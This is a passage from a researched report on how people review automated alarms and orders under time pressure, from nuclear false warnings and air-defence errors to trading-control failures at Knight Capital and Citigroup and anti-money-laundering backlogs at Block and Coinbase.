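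| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh attributes the sixfold rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference, so it does not show that the system was failing more often. The zeros after 1980 do not prove that the system had become safer either, because NORAD had changed its procedure. By 1985, if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, the commander would probably stop and look for a fault instead of convening a threat assessment conference.

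The threat assessment conferences also varied in seriousness. One in March 1980 followed the Soviet Union's firing of four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as troop training. The launches were real, and the projected path of one missile crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) by William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference mainly to end an alarm by making sure everyone knew there was no threat.

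These officers had very little to review by the standards of an ordinary review queue. If each of the 255 alarms in 1983 took 3.5 minutes to resolve, the year's total was about 15 hours. The danger was that an alarm might take longer to resolve than a missile would take to arrive.

### Alarms still unresolved at the deadline

In the 1980s, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott modelled this danger. They treated a false alarm as dangerous if it was still unresolved when leaders had to decide, or if it overlapped another alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, developed the first idea. They assume that resolution times have the same exponential spread as review times in the simple queue model. If the mean resolution time is y and leaders have a time w in which to decide, then

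share of alarms still unresolved = e^(−w/y).

Multiplying this share by the number of alarms a year gives the number that outlast the deadline each year. In Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), y lies between 1 and 6 minutes and is most likely 3.5. If American leaders are willing to act on one type of sensor, the most likely value of w is 20.25 minutes for a land-based missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine-launched one. The table applies these values to the 255 alarms of 1983, first as if all had indicated land-based missiles and then as if all had indicated submarine-launched ones.

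| Mean resolution time | Unresolved after 20.25 minutes | Unresolved after 3.25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | almost none | 10 a year |
| 3.5 minutes | 0.8 a year | about 100 a year |
| 6 minutes | 9 a year | about 150 a year |

With the middle value, a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes, shortening the deadline from 20.25 minutes to 3.25 increases the number of unresolved alarms almost 130-fold, from 0.8 a year to 100. Faster checking helps far more with the longer deadline. Halving the mean resolution time would reduce the 0.8 a year to about one in 400 years, but would only reduce the 100 a year to about 40.

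These numbers are illustrative, and those for the longer deadline depend heavily on the assumption that times are exponentially distributed. If every alarm took between two and five minutes, none would last 20.25 minutes. But some did take longer than five, such as one in June 1978, when a conference needed seven minutes to trace the alarm to a computer mistake in one radar system (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). That was fast enough for a land-based missile but not for one from a nearby submarine. The delay probably mattered little, because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence and an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start.

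An unresolved alarm also doesn't necessarily lead to a launch. In Barrett and colleagues' model, an unresolved alarm from a single sensor counts as evidence of an attack only during a crisis between the two countries. The appendix bases this on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and treated signs of an attack from any two of them as enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could supply the second sign.

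A 30-day crisis, about as long as American forces were on high alert over Cuba in 1962, would produce about 21 alarms at the 1983 rate. If all of them indicated submarine-launched missiles, about eight would still be unresolved after 3.25 minutes. If all indicated land-based missiles, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one was still unresolved after 20.25 minutes.

Leaders would still have to decide whether to fire. No past case shows how likely they would be to fire in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Their median estimate for a mistaken American or Russian launch is 0.9% a year, or 0.3% if it could happen only in a crisis. The 90% range for the first figure is 0.02% to 7%, so the median is a weak guide to the actual risk.

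The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but officers would have more time to resolve them.

### When two alarms overlap

Marsh objects that, in an earlier version of the model, Sennott and Crissey counted every missile display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. She counts only the six threat assessment conferences, or about one a year. She reasons that two false alarms could cause a launch against supposed land-based missiles only if the second began within 27 minutes of the first. She calculates that, at one alarm a year, the average wait for such a pair would be at least 19,467 years.

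Counting all 255 alarms gives a very different answer. If they are independent and last 3.5 minutes on average, a new alarm has a 0.17% chance of arriving while another is open, so alarms would overlap about once every two years and four months. At the 1977 rate of 43 alarms, they would overlap about once in 80 years. Most of these overlaps would be harmless, because the two alarms would come from the same type of sensor or indicate different launch points. Marsh requires alarms from two types of sensor that roughly agree on where the missiles came from and where they will land.

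The weakest point of both calculations is their assumption that false alarms are independent. A single fault in shared equipment can produce several at once, as happened in 1979 and 1980.

### How officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Many accounts say a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the same source calls a distortion.

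The same simulated attack appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon, but this did not confirm the warning, because all the screens were displaying the same data. Officers had to ask the sensor sites, whose radars were not detecting an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The same organisation reports elsewhere that satellite data had not confirmed an attack after six minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

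The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, when a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The SAC screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

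Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages.

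The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the coastal radars sent their data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD. Other radars reported only to NORAD, so SAC and the Pentagon had no separate source for that data. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, he was to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers.

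This comparison works when the fault lies between the sensors and the screen, but on 3 October 1979 the sensor itself was wrong. A radar on the West Coast detected a falling rocket body and reported it, with high confidence, as a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes listening to the call and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a more urgent type of call that would have included the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. If the missile had been real and aimed at a command post, waiting for the predicted time of impact could have left it too late to act.

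The best-known story from these years also involved independent sensors. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom told him that other warning systems had not detected any launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour.

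### How close the false alarms came to disaster

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war on 3 June, or on 6 June, when NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, because the crews had only minutes to escape a real attack and many more decisions would have been needed before an attack on the Soviet Union. Time reports that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. A commentary on the defence website Warrior Maven cites the senators' report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated, and notes that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference.

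Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argues that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. He also thinks that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting flaws in their design of the command system. There is some evidence for this. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request failed for lack of funds. It got a separate test site only after the false alarms.

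These writers are partly answering different questions. The senators' case is strong for June 1980, because officers recognised the error within minutes and took only steps they could reverse. It applies less to a crisis, when intelligence would already favour an attack and the other side might react to American precautions. When journalists asked after the 1980 alarms whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might begin one of their own, a US defence official would not rule it out.

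Six threat assessment conferences that led no further are also too few to show that the next would be safe. If we start with no view about how likely such a conference is to lead to a missile attack conference, and then observe six that did not, the average estimate for the seventh is still one in eight. Barrett and colleagues use this rule for events that have never happened. The one-in-eight estimate mostly reflects a lack of evidence, and the true chance may be far lower.

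Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite error. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers decided the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. Frequent false alarms might make officers slower to believe a true one. The records from these years cannot show whether this happened, because no attack came.

### The USS Vincennes

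On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

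The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings show an airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But an operator reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from a military aircraft still at the airport because he had not moved the area his equipment was interrogating. The crew came to believe they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter. As the aircraft came nearer, crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

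The short deadline was only part of the cause. It left little time to notice that the reports and the instruments disagreed. The false military code came from a mistake in operating the equipment. The report of a descent came from people misreading or misremembering correct numbers under stress, a mistake that training might have made less likely. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers used did not show altitude, which made this mistake harder to catch. The investigators recommended changing the display.

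The captain did not have to wait for an attack before defending his ship, and the aircraft had not answered radio warnings. He was likely to fire unless somebody could show him in time that the aircraft was harmless. Holding fire was dangerous too. Fourteen months earlier, the frigate *Stark* had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft whose missiles killed 37 of its crew.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

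Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. According to the British board of inquiry, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed their own battery was the target. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

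The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their battery's full communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, which limited what they could learn from other units. The board found that their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system but did not prepare them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

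The system first misclassified the Tornado as a missile, but a crew who expected such errors might have doubted the label. Waiting to check was dangerous, because it would have left the crew exposed if the missile had been real. Better communications could have helped without using up any of the minute they had to decide, because another unit might already have known that a Tornado was returning to base.

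The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system had operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and in those conditions even a low error rate can make most warnings false. If 5,000 friendly flights pass for each enemy missile, and the software mistakes one flight in 2,500 for a missile, it will mislabel two friendly aircraft for every real missile on the screen. A crew that always fired would be wrong two times out of three.

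## Automated trading and its risk controls

The Patriot crew had about a minute to judge one object, but trading software can send more than 1,000 orders in a second, so nobody approves individual orders at this speed. If a person needed ten seconds to check an order, a firm trading at that rate would need 10,000 people checking without a break, and prices would have moved before any of them finished.

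People at a trading firm set limits in advance, for example on the size of an order, and software applies them before an order leaves the firm. A trader can override a soft block, which produces a warning, but not a hard block. If a program malfunctions anyway, someone at the firm can use a kill switch to cancel its open orders and stop it sending more. An exchange can also pause trading for everybody. People still use their judgement when choosing the limits, and a badly chosen limit applies to every order until somebody changes it.

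### The market access rule

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange. A hedge fund that wants to trade there electronically uses a broker's identification code, and the broker is legally responsible for everything the fund does under that code. Until 2011, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange without any checks, a practice called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, issued when it adopted the rule, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of US stock trading. One broker put the share at 10% to 38%.

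Customers wanted direct routes to the exchange mainly because they were faster. These routes also helped firms keep their strategies confidential and lowered their costs, partly because exchanges gave discounts to high-volume brokers. The fastest systems responded in less than a thousandth of a second, so even a brief check could make a trader lose its place in line. A broker that insisted on checks would have slowed its own customers but not its rivals'. A rule that requires every broker to run checks removes most of that disadvantage.

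The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that repeats the same order by mistake. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, the program would enter $6 million worth of orders every second. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Under the rule, a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look mistaken in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must restrict access to authorised people, block trades that a customer may not legally make, and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

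The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's promise to check its own orders is not enough. A broker may hand over some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but the first broker remains responsible for them.

The rule sets no maximum order size. That is sensible, since a $10 million order is routine for some firms and would be a ruinous mistake for others. But a firm can have every control the rule lists and still set the limits too high to stop a mistaken order.

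### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the market access rule for a year when its software made more than four million unintended trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

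Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, its staff installed new code for SMARS to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the program's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

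Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When 212 customer orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server, they triggered the old code, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled.

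Knight had some warning before trading opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts or given anyone the job of reading them, and staff generally did not read them. Neither speed nor volume explains why nobody acted, since staff had an hour and a half and the messages all reported the same fault.

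Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when volume was high. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from.

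By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. If the combined total grew steadily from zero, it rose by about $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit within the first second. An automatic stop tied to that limit could have ended the episode almost immediately.

Knight's staff tried to repair the program while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it is a hard decision for a technician to make alone, because it also stops every customer's legitimate business.

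The original cause was therefore a missing procedure, and the lack of an automatic stop let the fault continue. Speed made the fault more expensive, because at a tenth of the pace, 45 minutes of confusion would have produced roughly a tenth of the trades. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and decided that they complied. In that review, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. After a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight made only narrow fixes for that desk. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

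### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had far more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. Two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million over the part the controls did not stop and other weaknesses in them. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the day of the mistake. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, adds the history.

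A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the program created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. To confirm the size, the trader looked at one field, which usually showed the basket's value. But a data feed was down and the program had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

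At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. The warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

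No single block stopped the rest of the sale. The orders met several different fates.

| Value | What happened |
|---|---|
| $248 billion | Hard blocks stopped these orders before they left the order-entry system |
| $7 billion | The next system rejected them because of missing data and closed markets |
| $163 billion | Automatic controls suspended them after they had begun to trade |
| about $25 billion | The trader cancelled them at 9:10 |
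| $1.4 billion | Sold on European exchanges |

Automatic controls dealt with about 94% of the basket, but the remainder, left for the trader to cancel, was still more than 400 times the intended sale. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard block on individual orders was set too high to be much use. It stopped any order above $2 billion, but the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion. Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million three days later. With that limit, the 291 orders that got through could have totalled at most $73 billion, instead of $196 billion. A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but nobody had added one in London.

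Another control was meant to suspend trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage, but it suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

The staff responsible for monitoring the trading did not catch the error in time either. Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass the alerts on. When the market fell, that desk called other traders and searched the news for the cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, received no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found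 the mistake alone, after noticing a large negative position where there should have been a positive one.

Bad design was the main cause. The pop-up technically provided for human review, but the reviewer had 711 items to read and one button to dismiss most of them. After an earlier mistake in November 2020, a trader had said that such pop-ups appeared frequently, often because of market data problems. People learn to click through warnings that usually turn out to be harmless. Internal auditors had also reported in 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks.

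Slow trading limited the damage. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread its sales over the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If the same orders had gone to market at once, the trader would have discovered the error too late.

Another accident at Citigroup, in May 2021, shows how much a manual kill switch depends on quick decisions. Software began sending about 600 orders a second for one share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technicians got approval from the trading desk and had cancelled the original order by 14:45, when the software had generated 1,066,493 orders. At that rate, about 650,000 of them could have come after the exchange noticed. Months earlier, staff had asked to remove a check that seemed redundant, and a software bug had disabled several others along with it. The firm's monitoring relied on one of those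 checks for its alerts, so it issued none.

### Supervisors' findings in 2026

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, was still reporting similar faults in 2026. Some firms set limits that made no sense for their business, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. Others raised a limit during the day without recording why, or failed to return it to its old value, as Citigroup had with its 15% threshold. Some excluded whole types of order from their price checks. Others let an exchange or software supplier set their limits, although the rule requires brokers to control these themselves.

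FINRA suggests that staff who release an order after a soft block follow written steps and record their reasons, and that a supervisor separately check those reasons. This would slow overrides, partly by design. Soft blocks would also have to be rare enough for staff to write a meaningful reason each time, since staff facing several hundred warnings in one list would soon be pasting in the same sentence.

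### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Knight and Citigroup each sent unintended orders. In the Flash Crash, regulators identified a deliberate sale as the trigger, and the program handling it followed its instructions.

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices had already fallen more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have sold the contracts as a single block or asked a broker or its own staff to manage the sale. It chose an algorithm that set the rate of sale at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order was completed.

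The rule depends on high volume meaning plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), calls this a "hot-potato" effect. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If trading firms then pass the same contracts around twice as often, volume doubles and the algorithm sells 18,000, even though nobody new wants to own them.

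By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before that. Traders who wanted to reduce their holdings for more than a few moments had sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, an automatic control on the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. IFM (2011), a financial education body, explains that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange does not execute any. The control is meant to stop a fall from triggering stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, because these sales can push the price down further. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according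 to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to offer to buy again. CME has an obvious interest in saying so, but regulators' slides from a meeting later in May also show the rebound starting with the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well, though members warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

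The timing is impressive, but it is only one case. An exchange pauses trading when prices are falling unusually fast, and such falls sometimes end on their own. Five seconds is enough time for trading programs to send new orders and for a person to notice that something is wrong, but not for a person to study the market.

The pause in futures trading did not protect the wider market. From about 2:45, the prices of many individual shares collapsed as buyers withdrew, and some shares traded for a penny. Most of these shares were trading on other exchanges, where trading continued during the pause.

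Researchers disagree about how much blame high-frequency traders deserve for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied that day's trading records in *The Flash Crash* and concluded that these traders did not cause it. That is compatible with the official account, in which their rapid reselling made an existing fall worse. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

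The mutual fund company designed its sale badly. A person exercised judgement over the sale only once, at the start, and left out the most important limit. An instruction to stop selling if the price fell by 2%, for example, would have interrupted it. Because other traders' programs were so fast, the clumsy instruction then led to a crisis within minutes. The algorithm ran for 19 minutes, long enough for someone watching it to switch it off.

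### Price bands and trading halts

After the crash, American exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares. Two of the early pauses, for the Washington Post Company in June 2010 and the utility Progress Energy that September, followed order-entry mistakes, the kind of error the pauses were meant to catch.

Price bands, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, have since replaced the circuit breakers for individual U.S. stocks. For most large companies, shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading in it for at least five minutes. If a share has averaged $100, for example, a mistaken order to sell at any price can push the price down only to $95, where the order waits for buyers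 or for a pause.

Price bands limit how far a price can move, but not how much a firm can lose. In about half of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by accident, the price moved by less than 5% or Knight accounted for too little of the trading for the SEC to single them out. Knight could have built up huge positions in those stocks without reaching a band, and only a limit on the firm's own exposure would have stopped it.

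The American stock market as a whole also has halts. Before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20% at any time, the market closes for the day.

Halts may also do harm. A trader who has to raise cash today and sees the market down 6% has a reason to sell before a halt at 7% locks her in. If enough traders do the same, they cause the halt they are trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. One example comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt at a fall of 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading. Three days later, it fell 5% within minutes of opening and reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the system that night.

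China's two thresholds were so close together that anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell for the rest of the day, whereas the American ones are further apart. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days, and the market never reached the 13% threshold. On two of those days, the market still closed well below the level at which trading had paused. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges in the group were assessing their own system.

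This evidence does not show how much halts help on average. Halts occur on the worst days, so markets with halts will look more turbulent than markets without them even if halts do some good. A fair test would compare similar falls with and without a halt, but regulators cannot ethically or practically assign halts at random during a panic. Too many separate halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, price bands in American markets triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds whose value depends on the shares they hold. Traders could not easily work out what a fund was worth while trading in some of those shares was paused.

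### Limits on trades and limits on strikes

Trading limits work well when the information they need is in the order itself. Software can multiply the number of shares by the price and compare the result with a $2 million limit. The software may have the wrong price, as at Citigroup, but a firm can program it to block the order when the price is missing. For a strike, the equivalent of the order's value is the number of civilians it will kill. American forces had a limit on civilian deaths too, the noncombatant cutoff value that Khan described, but they had to estimate the number of deaths, and a wrong entry in the target file could put the estimate well under the limit.

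A dollar limit on trading still allows some losses. A firm that sets the limit at $2 million has decided it can survive a mistake of that size and ask its shareholders to bear it. A commander could limit a targeting program to ten strikes an hour. That would keep a fault from repeating hundreds of times before anyone noticed, but the first strike could still destroy a school.

Exchanges can also undo some trades, which nobody can do with a military strike. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge. The cancellations caused problems because a trader who had bought a share cheaply and already resold it could lose the purchase while the sale stood. CME Group asked for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades exchanges would cancel.

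Automatic pauses suit some military decisions better than others. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds because every trader has to stop at once. Air-defence crews cannot make an attacker stop, but if a strike can wait, an automatic check could hold it when two databases disagree about the target. Such a check could have caught the Minab error only if someone had already connected the two databases.

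## Backlogs of money-laundering alerts

A trading firm can block a bad order before sending it, but banks usually look for money laundering after a payment has gone through. Bank analysts have days or weeks for each case instead of seconds, yet they still fall behind when software raises more alerts than they can examine.

### From payment to report

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. American banks and payment companies must watch for it, and most use software that raises alerts by applying fixed rules to each customer's transactions or scoring how unusual they are. *Consent Order*, a January 2023 agreement between the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which licenses such companies, gives the example of a customer who normally moves small sums and suddenly moves much larger ones. The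 threshold can depend on the customer's risk rating, so the same payment may trigger an alert for a high-risk customer but not for a low-risk one.

An analyst examines the alert and either closes it or escalates it for a fuller investigation. If the company finds no reasonable explanation for the activity, it must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that makes these reports available to law enforcement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank, a bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the activity, or within 60 in certain circumstances.

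This is review afterwards, so a backlog doesn't hold up any payments. It gives a launderer more time to make them.

### Why most alerts are false

Launderers are a tiny minority of customers, so even accurate software mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a payment company has a million customers, of whom 100 launder money. In one month its software flags 90 of the launderers and one in every 1,000 of the other customers. That produces about 1,090 alerts, and only one in 12 concerns a launderer.

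The proportion was similar at U.S. Bank. When the bank re-examined old transactions that it had not monitored properly, 24,179 new alerts led to 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. The share of useful alerts may have been higher, since one report can cover several alerts. A similar but second-hand figure comes from a contributor to the website Finextra, who writes that, according to the consultancy McKinsey, up to 90% of alerts are false.

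When most alerts are false, careless work is hard to notice. An analyst who closed all 1,090 alerts unread would be right 92% of the time. Suppose careful analysts report 80 of the 90 launderers, hurried ones report only 50, and neither group reports anyone innocent. The hurried analysts miss 44% of the launderers instead of 11%, but they close 95% of alerts instead of 93%, a difference that a manager could easily attribute to the software producing slightly more false alerts.

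Banks also receive no complaints about the launderers they miss. A bank learns of card fraud it missed when the cardholder calls, but a launderer has no reason to report the laundering.

Individual payments can also look harmless. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025) with Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, mentions a report on 91 people who together held 16,811 accounts. They moved $1.6 million in 19,518 transactions, an average of $82 each. An analyst who saw only one of those payments would have had little reason to report it.

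### How Block's backlog grew

Most of the detailed public evidence on alert backlogs comes from enforcement cases like this one. These cases can show how a company failed, but not how common such failures are, because regulators do not publish orders about companies that kept up with their alerts or about those whose failures nobody has discovered.

Block had about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. NYDFS found that the company had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate and how many staff it would need. Block had also introduced new monitoring tools, which added to the backlog by raising more alerts.

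A modest shortage of staff can create a backlog this large if it lasts. If the growth took two years, about 300 more alerts arrived each working day than analysts cleared. If an analyst can clear 20 a day, 15 more analysts would have kept the backlog from growing. Block would have needed more than 200 analysts to clear all 169,000 alerts in two months at the same pace.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a report. But between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. When an alert led to a report, the filing came an average of 129 days after the alert, and in some cases more than a year after. If the company does nothing until it files, a customer who launders $5,000 a day will have moved $645,000 by day 129, compared with $150,000 by day 30.

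Block paid $40 million to settle the case, which also covered other failings, according to Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025).

### Coinbase's thousand contractors

Coinbase grew even faster. Sign-ups in May 2021 were 15 times their January 2020 level, and monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level. By the end of 2021, the company had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. More than 14,000 high-risk customers were also waiting for deeper background checks. NYDFS blamed understaffing, poor forecasting and an inadequate case-management system.

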